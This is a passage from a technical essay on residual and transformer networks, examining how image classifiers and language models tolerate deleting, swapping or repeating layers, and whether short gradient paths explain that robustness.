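The decline can be steep in small models. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed random blocks from several image classifiers. ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, lost almost all its accuracy when a third of them were removed. ViT-L, which has 24 blocks, kept an accuracy of about 75% after losing the same share, and so did RepLKNet, a convolutional network with residual connections and very large filters. They left ResNet out of the comparison because it was much more fragile than ViT-B. So even ResNets, the networks Veit and colleagues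 made their claim about, don't always tolerate deletion.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed blocks whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input. Deleting one block from a 12-block ViT-Base lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 7 percentage points, and deleting four lowered it from 80.3% to 3.3%. The VGG comparison lacked a residual network with few blocks as a control, and this model comes close to being one. It withstood one deletion far better than the VGG did, which suggests that residual connections help. But its accuracy still fell steeply with further deletions, despite its 4,096 paths.

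The selection rule may account for some of this damage. It averages over all tokens, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that later blocks barely change the patch tokens but rapidly change the class token. A late block can therefore look dispensable on average and still matter for the answer. However, the rule cannot explain why DeiT-Base tolerated roughly twice as many removals as ViT-Base before it collapsed, because the same rule was used for both. The two models have the same architecture, but DeiT-Base was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class set, with strong data augmentation and regularisation.

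Deeper models held up better. DINOv2, a 40-block model that learned its features without labels, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after losing ten blocks. The table sets the main results beside the share of paths that remained:

| Network | Blocks removed | How chosen | Paths left | Accuracy lost (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 54 | at random | 1 in 1,024 | about 14 | Veit and colleagues |
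| ResNet with stochastic depth, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 54 | least damaging | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.23 | Korol and colleagues |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 4 of 12 | at random | 1 in 16 | nearly all of 84 | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-L, ImageNet | 8 of 24 | at random | 1 in 256 | about 10 | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 4 of 12 | by similarity | 1 in 16 | 77 | Viespoli and Nanni |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 10 of 40 | by similarity | 1 in 1,024 | about 1.4 | Viespoli and Nanni |

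The rows differ in data, training and choice of blocks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. But the two 12-block models lost the most accuracy even though they kept the largest share of their paths. Depth is a better guide to the loss than the share of paths kept, perhaps because each block in a deep network contributes less, but it is still unreliable. SwinV2, a 24-block vision transformer with downsampling between its stages, began to lose accuracy after Viespoli and Nanni had removed only a few blocks.

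### Dependence between the parts

Viespoli and Nanni were also surprised to find that removing whole blocks from DINOv2 did less damage than removing only the attention or MLP part of each. Removing ten whole blocks left 98.4% of the original accuracy, while removing only the attention part of ten blocks left 83.7%, and removing only the MLP part left 89.5%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that removing a whole block from their models did more damage than removing either part, and they inferred that the parts of a block had adapted to each other only to a limited extent. In DINOv2, attention and MLP may partly offset each other, so that removing only one leaves the other's effect uncorrected. The DINOv2 comparison isn't quite clean, because Viespoli and Nanni ranked blocks, attention parts and MLP parts separately and may have removed them from different depths.

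Viespoli and Nanni also froze the damaged networks and trained new linear classifiers on top of them for 12 other image datasets. ViT-Base then tolerated moderate deletions that had been catastrophic with its original classifier. DINOv2 kept a median of 98.0% of its accuracy after losing half of its 80 attention and MLP parts. If a deletion shifts the features in a consistent direction, as in the running-total example, a new classifier can learn to correct for the shift. Much of the original damage may therefore have come from a mismatch with the old classifier rather than from lost information. However, the recovery may partly reflect easier tasks, since these datasets pose different tasks from ImageNet and some have only three or four classes.

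Similarity between neighbouring blocks could also explain why deleting blocks can do little harm. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, found that the blocks of vision transformers form contiguous groups with similar outputs. They trained a single block to replace each group and obtained models of half the depth that remained competitive on natural images. In their view, a series of small updates is enough to produce such groups. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that training with stochastic depth strengthens the grouping.

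In the late blocks of the self-supervised models that Tomar and colleagues measured, however, the block's contribution was larger than the representation it was added to. The idea of many small corrections therefore doesn't fit either, at least for those blocks.

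## Whether the paths that matter are short

Veit and colleagues claimed that paths behave like an ensemble and that the ones that matter are short. Either claim could be true without the other. An average of 50 deep plain networks is an ensemble with no short paths. The running total described earlier is not an ensemble, even though every contribution passes through only one block.

Littwin and Wolf (2016) pointed out in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that deep residual networks are more accurate than actual ensembles of standard networks. Short paths may explain why residual networks are easy to train, but they do not explain this higher accuracy, which is another reason to keep the claims separate.

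### How path lengths are distributed

The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. A network with n blocks has C(n, x) paths of length x, the number of ways to choose x blocks from n, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on n/2. In a 54-block network, one path enters all 54 blocks, 54 paths enter exactly one block, and more than 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35.

The typical path is half as deep as the network when all paths are weighted equally, but Veit and colleagues argued that longer paths count for less because they carry less gradient. They tested this by running batches of training images forward through a trained 54-block network, then picking k blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the block's function at those k blocks and only through the skip connection at the others, which isolates one path of length k. They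 recorded the norm of the gradient that reached the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each length.

The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with path length. Multiplying the norm at each length by the number of paths of that length gave an estimate of their total gradient. Almost all of the total across lengths came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These effective paths make up 0.45% of all paths.

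A simple model reproduces this range. If each block on a path multiplies the gradient by r, the total from length x is

C(n, x) · rˣ

which peaks near n · r/(1 + r). With n = 54 and r = 1/4, a value chosen here to fit the reported range, the peak is at 10 to 11 blocks and about 98% of the total lies between 5 and 17. There are about 20,000 times as many paths of length 27 as of length 11, but each carries about four billion times less gradient.

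The measurement covers only the gradient at the input, which has travelled the farthest. The gradient for the weights of block 50 passes through at most four later blocks, regardless of how the early blocks behave.

### Cancellation between paths

Multiplying a typical gradient norm by the number of paths gives the combined size of the gradients only if they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, the sum would grow with the square root of the number of paths. The effective paths would then be even shorter, with the peak in the model above moving from about 11 blocks to 3, because cancellation would reduce the total most at the lengths with the most paths.

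Systematic cancellation can have the opposite effect. Take two blocks that act on single numbers and have derivatives of 0.5 and −0.5. The gradient is

(1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75

In absolute value, the two paths of length one together contribute 1.0 and the path of length two contributes 0.25. But the two paths of length one have opposite signs and cancel, so the path of length two accounts for the whole difference between 0.75 and 1.

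*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps the signs. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to its actual value, and integrates each path's product of derivatives along the way. The results add up exactly to the change in the output, even in a nonlinear network. In the earlier example with y₀ = 0.6, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = max(x − 1, 0), a baseline of 0 gives 0.6 to each of the two paths that skip f₂ and 0.1 to each of the two that enter it. The total is 1.4, which includes the 0.2 that no path produced when run separately.

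Liu and colleagues applied the method to a small plain network trained on handwritten digits, where each path runs from neuron to neuron. They followed the 16,384 paths leading out of one neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of those paths had large effects, but the effects nearly cancelled out. They also found pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer whose contributions opposed each other.

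Cancellation can therefore be large, but they chose that neuron because its net effect was small, and all paths in a plain network have the same length. It is still unclear how much cancellation distorts the range of 5 to 17 blocks. Adding up signed contributions by path length in a residual network would measure this directly.

### Training without long paths

Veit and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a 54-block network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. With 23 blocks active, paths average 11.5 blocks in length, and over 99% are between 5 and 17 blocks long. The network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained with all blocks active, and the difference was not statistically significant.

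Long paths therefore do not need to carry gradient during training. They may still matter at test time, because every block on a long path also lies on many short paths and can be trained by the gradient through those. When all 54 blocks run, the input to each block includes everything the earlier blocks added.

Skipping blocks at random can itself help training, as it did with stochastic depth. A similar benefit could have hidden any harm from leaving out the long paths.

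The test also does not confirm the exact range, because it matches the number of paths of each length rather than the gradient they carry. If each block still passed on a quarter of the gradient, most of the gradient in a 23-block network would come from paths about four or five blocks long. The safer conclusion is that training does not need more than 23 blocks at a time.

### Which paths survive a deletion

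Deleting blocks removes more of the long paths than of the short ones. A path of length x survives the deletion of d blocks only if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain, so the surviving fraction is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For ten deletions from 54 blocks and paths of length 5, this is

(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) ≈ 0.34

The table gives the result for other lengths. Its last row weights each path by the gradient it carries in the model above, with r = 1/4. The weighted share of paths that survives d deletions is then (1 + r)⁻ᵈ.

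| Paths in a 54-block network | Left after 1 deletion | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| Length 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Length 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| Length 27 | 50% | 0.04% | below 0.001% |
| All, counted equally | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| All, weighted by gradient | 80% | 11% | 1.2% |

Veit and colleagues used this formula to explain their deletion curve. They argued that the loss is small after ten deletions because many effective paths remain, and those are the paths that matter for performance.

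The formula improves on the plain path count, since about 11% of the gradient-weighted total survives ten deletions, compared with 0.1% of all paths. But ten deletions still remove two thirds of the paths of length 5 and nine tenths of those of length 10, yet the network classified about 80% of images correctly. A single deletion removes a fifth of the weighted total but usually had no noticeable effect.

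Predicting accuracy from these fractions also requires a rule for how accuracy depends on them, which the 2016 paper does not give. Losing 89% of the effective paths should severely reduce accuracy if the network needs their full sum, but should barely affect it if the network averages independent paths. The measured drop in accuracy lies between the two, so the formula is compatible with the curve but does not predict it.

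It also gives the same result for every set of ten blocks, although Korol and colleagues found that the choice of blocks can change accuracy greatly. The weights come from gradients at the input, which may not match what each path contributes to the classification.

### Changes during training

Littwin and Wolf argued that the effective paths get longer during training. They analysed a fully connected residual network with ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs, and derived a weight for each path length. The formula has almost the same form as the one above, with a quantity β in place of r, so in very deep networks the weight concentrates in a narrow band around β/(1 + β) of the full depth.

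β depends on the width of the network, the scale of its weights and the probability that a ReLU is active. Under a common initialisation it equals that probability, which is below 1, so the peak starts at less than half the depth. If half the units are active, it starts at a third. If the weights then grew until β reached 2, it would move to two thirds.

Littwin and Wolf attribute this growth mainly to batch normalisation, which divides each block's output by its standard deviation, which rises with depth, and multiplies the result by a learned scale that starts at 1. Later blocks therefore contribute little at first, and very short paths dominate. As those paths approach a minimum of the loss, more of the remaining gradient comes from longer paths, and this gradient increases the scales of the blocks they pass through. Littwin and Wolf proved a version of this for a network with a single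 residual connection.

The derivation assumes that ReLUs switch on independently and that weights are spread evenly over the network. Littwin and Wolf acknowledge that the assumptions behind such models do not hold in practice. In their small experiment, the batch normalisation scales of a 10-layer network rose as it learned to tell apart 50 clusters of random points. In a network without batch normalisation, the weights grew.

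That is the direction the theory predicts, but it is only indirect evidence about path lengths. Veit and colleagues found effective paths of 5 to 17 blocks in a network that was already trained, so if its paths had lengthened during training, they were still well short of half the network's depth. Repeating the gradient sampling at several points during training would test this more directly.

### Widening instead of deepening

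If only short paths matter, a shallow network with more computation in each block should match a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting k functions side by side in every block:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ¹(yᵢ₋₁) + … + fᵢᵏ(yᵢ₋₁)

They compared these widened networks with ordinary residual networks that had about the same number of parameters. The errors on CIFAR-10 are medians of five runs:

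| Parameters | Ordinary network | Error | Widened network (k = 4) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

The 30-layer network has 14 blocks, so none of its paths is longer than 14 blocks. It still did at least as well as the 54-block network. This is stronger evidence than the retraining test, because the long paths are missing both in training and at test time. It shows that a network can reach this accuracy without long paths, but not that the 54-block network leaves its own long paths unused.

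Abdi and Nahavandi took the result as support for the ensemble view because they counted 2ᵏⁿ paths in the widened network, about as many as in the deep one. But functions in the same block do not feed into each other, so a path can pass through at most one of them. That leaves (k + 1)ⁿ paths, or about six billion in the 30-layer network, compared with 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion, in the 110-layer one. The widened network therefore matched the deep one with roughly three million times fewer paths. This supports the claim that short paths are enough, but not the idea that residual networks are accurate because they have many paths.

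Some depth was still necessary. The 8-layer network, which has only three blocks, did clearly worse than its deeper counterpart. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network with two functions per block had a higher error than an ordinary 34-layer network (27.39% against 26.73%). A 101-layer network, also with two functions per block, had a slightly lower error than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53% against 21.66%).

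Abdi and Nahavandi explain the advantage of widening by supposing that the range of effective path lengths grows more slowly than depth. Exponential decay of the gradient is not enough for this, because with a fixed r the peak at n · r/(1 + r) grows in proportion to n. The factor r would also have to fall as networks get deeper. That is plausible, since He and colleagues had found smaller layer outputs in deeper residual networks, but the widening experiment did not measure whether r falls.

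Dherin and Munn's scaled networks also suggest that very short paths are not ideal. If r roughly equals their scale λ, then at depth 100 the average effective path passes through one block when λ = 1/n and about nine when λ = 1/√n. The networks with λ = 1/√n were more accurate, but longer paths may not be the reason, because a larger λ also gives each block more influence.

### Path lengths in transformers

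The decay found in an image network may not carry over to language models. If each layer passed on the gradient at nearly full strength, r would be close to 1 and the lengths of the effective paths would centre on half the network's depth. Garcia's Jacobian norms do not give r, because they measure the largest possible stretch rather than the typical one. The factor can also vary within a model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layer contributions relative to the residual stream drop sharply near the middle.

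Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured path lengths in a language model indirectly. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from a small number of interpretable features. They traced how the features influenced one another while holding attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The average path from the input embeddings to the output had length 3.7 when each transcoder covered one layer, and 2.3 when its features could write to all later layers.

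These figures are much smaller than the number of layers, but they depend on the method. On a prompt about capital cities, the single-layer version produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such merging can misrepresent how the original model works. Steps that only pass through an attention head do not count toward the length. The calculation also discards the signs of the connections, by taking absolute values or setting negative ones to zero, so it has the same problem with cancellation as the 2016 estimate.

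Two other recent measurements could be mistaken for path length. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that 780 connections between pairs of layers span a weighted average of about four layers. This is the distance spanned by a single connection, and a path can contain many connections. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) computes an "effective depth" for 16 language models. This measures how similar the residual stream is at different layers, so a low value does not mean that the paths are short.

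## Deleting or swapping one layer of a language model

Deleting one layer from a language model usually does little harm, as it did in the deep image networks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on the Pile, the large text dataset that Pythia models were trained on. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity by an amount the paper calls nearly imperceptible.

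The 2023 paper's authors knew of no earlier attempt to repeat Veit and colleagues' deletions on a transformer, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues had removed single blocks from vision transformers two years earlier. The first block was the exception there too. The 2023 paper also traces the first layer's special role back to the residual networks of 2016, but the exceptions Veit and colleagues singled out were the downsampling blocks.

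Lad and colleagues deleted layers in more models and also tried swapping them. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2). For the main comparison, they deleted or swapped one layer at a time in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and ran each altered model on a million tokens of the Pile.

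Models with one layer deleted or swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original top-token predictions without retraining. This range must exclude changes to the first layer, which ruined every model. Changing the middle layers did the least damage.

Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one of them. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. Layer 4 runs directly on the output of layer 2 in both cases, so the only difference is whether layer 3 still adds its output afterwards. A layer's output therefore helped even when it was added late, as the earlier estimate from Jacobians would suggest. Lad and colleagues took the result as a sign that some of the operations commute, and called for further experiments. But a swap can do less harm than a deletion even if the order matters a good deal, as long as the late output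 still helps.

They also compared the outputs of layers before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In roughly the first half of these models, an MLP that ran one place early produced an output closer to that of the MLP it displaced than to its own usual output. Its output seems to have depended more on the state it received than on its own weights. In the second half, MLPs kept producing their usual outputs after a swap, and these were nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. Overlap between adjacent MLPs is therefore unlikely to explain why the models tolerated the deletion of many of these later layers.

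### The first layer and the last

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, left the models' predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding and puts tokens into the form that later layers work with. They describe it as a function of the current token alone, which is true of the first MLP in a Pythia model, since it runs alongside attention and receives only the embedding. But the first layer's attention heads take in other tokens, and the first MLP in GPT-2 receives the heads' output, so both depend on more than the current token.

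*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) reports measurements on GPT-2 Small that fit the idea that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding. The residual stream vector becomes about 11 times longer in the first layer, so that layer's output must be at least ten times as long as the embedding. Deleting the layer removes most of the vector, so the usual reason for expecting a deletion to be harmless, that each layer adds little, doesn't apply. Normalisation before the next layer can restore the vector's length, but not its missing content.

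The last layer is a less clear case. Swapping it with the one before was similarly catastrophic in Pythia models, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. It is hard to say why, because the two families differ in several ways:

- OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and may teach a network to cope with missing inputs.
- GPT-2 XL spreads 1.5 billion parameters over 48 layers, about 31 million per layer. Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers with about 50 million each, not counting its embedding and unembedding.
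- GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, and Pythia runs them in parallel.
- The test text came from the Pile, which was Pythia's training data but not GPT-2's.

Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL behaved more smoothly than Pythia 1.4B because it was trained with dropout and has more layers. Testing the effect of dropout would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

The fragility of Pythia's last layer also seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which deleting any layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first did almost no harm. One reason may be that a swap at the end of the network can do more harm than a deletion. Deleting the last layer removes its output from the state that the unembedding receives. Swapping the last two layers makes the last layer run too early, and the second-to-last layer then runs on a state that already contains the last layer's output.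 MLP outputs are largest in the final layers, so that state may be very unlike anything the second-to-last layer received in training, and no later layer remains to correct the result. Garcia's measurements suggest another reason: the last layer of Pythia-410M can magnify a change in its input about twelvefold. These reasons may not fully resolve the conflict, because Lad and colleagues describe changes to the last layer as generally catastrophic for benchmark scores, without limiting this to swaps.

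Removing the last few layers harms some models much more than others. When Basu and colleagues removed the last four, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 9.7 in LLaMA-2-7B, from about 6 to 62 in Mistral-7B, and from 13.5 to 2,467 in Qwen3.5-2B. Removing four layers chosen by their own method raised it to 8.6, 9.0 and 33.4, respectively. These figures do not show the effect of removing the last layer alone, and four layers are a larger share of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers than of the other two models' 32.

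### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine this uneven sensitivity with other measurements and propose that language models work in four stages.

In the first stage, detokenization, early layers assemble words and names from their tokens. Evidence for this includes the first layer's sensitivity and the way attention heads focus on the nearest preceding tokens in early layers, then become less local with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B seems to join words that span several tokens. At the last token of such a word, it attends most strongly to the word's first token, but it does not do this for random sequences of tokens.

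The second stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes properties such as a word's meaning in context but makes little progress towards a prediction. Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the states after each layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Over the same early and middle layers, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate state, gave predictions still spread over many tokens.

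Neither result is very strong. The classifiers' best accuracy was in the low 60s percent, on a task where guessing gets 50%. The logit lens can make a model seem undecided when it is not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows that different layers may represent the same information differently, which the logit lens ignores. With a learned correction for each layer, the same intermediate states yield much better predictions, which improve smoothly with depth. Some of the apparent delay before the model starts to form a prediction may therefore come from the logit lens itself.

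The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint. From there on, prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, become more common in all 16 models. The logit lens predictions narrow over the same layers. Lad and colleagues also count these layers' tolerance of deletion as evidence, because it would be expected if many neurons supported the same prediction.

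In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model removes unlikely candidates. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers. To test this stage, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of a model made its final predictions more concentrated. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores.

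The deletion results support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the first layer, and in some models the last, from the rest. They don't separate the second stage from the third, because deleting a layer from either one does little damage. The evidence for that boundary comes from the neuron counts, the logit lens and the changes in layer outputs after a swap. Lad and colleagues also found groups of neighbouring layers with similar representations, but some of this similarity is automatic, since each layer adds its output to the previous state of the residual stream.

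*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, presents the stages as a hypothesis. They are best read as average trends, because their boundaries are approximate, several stages can overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may differ from the average.

### Residual connections as an explanation

Lad and colleagues suspect that language models tolerate the deletion or swapping of a layer partly because of their residual connections. They think the residual stream lets training build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel and contribute to the same prediction, so the model depends less on any one layer. They cite prediction and suppression neurons as evidence that several routes support the same output. This explanation is close to Veit and colleagues' ensemble idea.

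Their experiment cannot test this explanation directly, because all 16 models have residual connections. The connections alone also cannot explain why deleting some layers does more damage than deleting others. The first layer has a residual connection like every other, and deleting any single layer leaves half the paths, yet the model fails when the first is deleted. The damage also depends on what the missing layer would have added and how the later layers respond.

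Basu and colleagues studied a more specific mechanism, in which later additions to the residual stream dilute an error. They added a small disturbance to the embedding and measured how its size relative to the stream changed from layer to layer. For each layer they calculated

ρ = (growth of the error / growth of the stream)²

If the error doubles in length while the stream triples, ρ is 4/9, and the error has shrunk relative to the stream. In GPT-2 Small, ρ was below 1 at all 11 steps between layers. It was below 1 at only 17 of 31 steps in Mistral-7B and 18 of 35 in Qwen3-8B. The error grew relative to the stream at nearly half the steps in these larger models, so dilution is not a general explanation. A small disturbance to the embedding is also much milder than removing a whole layer.

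### Single deletions in LLaMA-2-7B

Removing a single layer from a language model usually does little damage. In 2026, Basu and colleagues removed single layers from LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model released in 2023. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.47 on their test text. For 21 of the 31 layers they could test, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. The smallest increase, 0.22 points, came from removing layer 12 (counting from 0).

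An increase of 0.5 points is small but not negligible. It is 9% of the original perplexity, and it lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 18.3% to 16.8%. For about a third of the tested layers, the increase was at least this large. The increases in Pythia 6.9B may have been similar. An increase of this size adds only 0.09 to the average loss, which would hardly show on a graph that also has to fit the loss without the first layer.

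Removing either layer 0 or layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B was catastrophic, so the first layer is not always the only exception. Basu and colleagues expected layers with ρ close to 1 to be the easiest to remove. Layer 0 had a ρ of 9.41, but layer 1 had a ρ of 1.13, not much further from 1 than the 1.043 of layer 12, which was harmless to remove. Across the model's layers, the correlation between the distance of ρ from 1 and the damage from removal was 0.46.

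In Mistral-7B that correlation was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.48. This fits the idea that deleting a layer is harmless when that layer adds little, but relative size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A layer such as layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B might be indispensable because it sets up something that many later layers rely on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes a possible example in Pythia 12B, where layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such large variance that they dominate the statistics of all later states. Earlier work found that removing such coordinates can badly damage a transformer. Layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B might have a similar role, but this is a guess. One could test it by deleting the layer and adding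 back only its largest coordinates.

All the models in these single-layer experiments are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many MLPs. Deleting a layer would change the input to all later routers, and even a small change can send a token to a different MLP. The results therefore may not apply to mixture-of-experts models. They also may not apply to models much larger than those tested, which had up to about 7 billion parameters.

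### What a small average loss can hide

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a small increase can hide much worse predictions for a few of them. Suppose that deleting a layer raises the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B by 0.5 points and that the whole increase falls on one token in 50. The probability of each affected token then drops by a factor of about 79, for example from 80% to 1%. Predictions of rare names and numbers could worsen this much with little effect on the average. Reporting the loss separately for common and rare tokens would reveal this damage.

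Damage can also be concentrated in particular tasks, and perplexity measures it imperfectly. Basu and colleagues compared the effects of removing two sets of four layers from LLaMA-2-7B. Removing the first set gave a slightly lower perplexity (8.63 against 8.77), but removing the second gave higher average accuracy on four benchmarks (68.2% against 65.1%). The intact model scored 72.3%. Each benchmark had only 300 questions, so the difference between the two sets is suggestive but not conclusive.

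Lad and colleagues found that scores on three benchmarks followed much the same pattern across layers as KL divergence. However, none of the benchmarks requires the model to write a long answer. In HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the model chooses between given answers, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

Generating a long answer is a harder test than predicting existing text because errors can accumulate. When researchers measure perplexity or top-token agreement on existing text, the damaged model receives the correct preceding text at every position. When it generates text, it continues from its own output. If it agrees with the intact model on 95% of top tokens, and disagreements fall at random, their outputs will first differ after about 20 tokens on average. At 72% agreement, this happens after about four.

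Many of these differences will be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But even rare mistakes matter if the model cannot recover from them. If a deletion adds a 0.1% chance of such a mistake at each token, top-token agreement would barely change, yet 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one. Detecting this damage requires letting the altered model write complete answers and checking whether they are correct.

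## Removing several layers and why redundancy tests disagree

Deleting most single layers from a language model does little damage, but the damage can grow quickly when several are deleted together. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and a perplexity of 5.47. If the effects of single deletions multiplied, removing eight of the 21 layers whose individual removal raises perplexity least would bring it to at most 11. When Basu and colleagues removed eight layers, the best selection rule they tried gave a perplexity of 14.2.

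### Removing up to half of the layers

The best-known results date from 2024. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of neighbouring layers from models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each possible run of n layers, they measured how far the residual stream turned between the start of the run, x, and its end, x′:

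d = (1/π) · arccos(x · x′ / (|x| |x′|))

They removed the run with the smallest d. In some experiments they then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text.

On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to 25%, the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only modestly and delayed the drop slightly.

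Fine-tuning made much more difference to the loss on ordinary text than to MMLU accuracy. Without it, the loss jumped to the level of guessing at about the same point as MMLU accuracy fell to that level. With fine-tuning, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past that point. So only the fine-tuned models got worse gradually over the whole range, while the pruned networks that weren't fine-tuned broke down much earlier.

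Fine-tuning also made the choice of layers less important. Removing the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last, worked badly before fine-tuning but almost as well as the similarity rule afterward. Gromov and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers meet, rather than adding knowledge.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored layers one at a time by Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of its input, and removed the layers with the lowest scores. Garcia reports that *ShortGPT* pruned up to 25% of LLaMA-2 this way, but the rule failed in his own tests on Llama-3.1-8B. It selected layers 2, 3 and 5, whose removal raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three randomly chosen layers. A layer can change the direction of the residual stream very little and still add something that later layers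 need.

### Which tasks fail first

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy on MMLU stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so long answers alone do not seem to cause the early failures. However, the intact model scored only about 43% in that version of MMLU, compared with 69% without written reasoning, so it had less accuracy to lose.

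Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found the steepest declines on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. They concluded that reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than "semantic" tasks do. But they agree with Gromov and colleagues only about GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues treated HellaSwag as a reasoning task that failed early, while Sun, Pickett and colleagues counted it among the semantic tasks that held up better.

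GSM8K scores may also fall more easily because of how the benchmark is scored. One wrong digit can make an answer wrong, whereas a multiple-choice answer becomes wrong only if the model scores another option above the right one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an altered Llama-2-7B set up the right calculations but gave 42 × 3 as 142.

### Skipping, reordering and repeating the middle layers

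Sun and colleagues changed a group of middle layers in Llama-2-7B in six ways, without fine-tuning. The table lists the changes from least to most damaging, by median score across five benchmarks.

| Treatment of the middle layers | What changes |
|---|---|
| Parallel, three rounds | All receive the same input, and their average output goes through the group twice more |
| Random order | Each runs once, in shuffled order |
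| Reverse order | Each runs once, last to first |
| Parallel, one round | All receive the same input, and the next layer receives their average output |
| Skipped | None runs |
| Centre layer repeated | Copies of the centre layer replace all the others |

Every treatment that kept the layers' own computations did less damage than skipping the layers, while repeating the centre layer in their place did far more damage than skipping. The repeated layer kept adding to the residual stream until the stream no longer resembled anything the later layers had received in training. The middle layers can therefore work on one another's outputs, but they do not all compute the same thing.

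Running M layers in parallel removes every path that enters two or more of them. Only M + 1 routes through the group remain, compared with 2ᴹ in the intact model. The test also changes the size of each layer's contribution. If each output includes the residual connection, averaging gives

x + (1/M) · (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x))

so ten parallel layers each contribute a tenth of their usual amount. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M. They suggest that some layers contribute only once they receive suitable input, but M rounds would also restore the contributions to about their full size. Adding the parallel outputs instead of averaging them would separate the two explanations.

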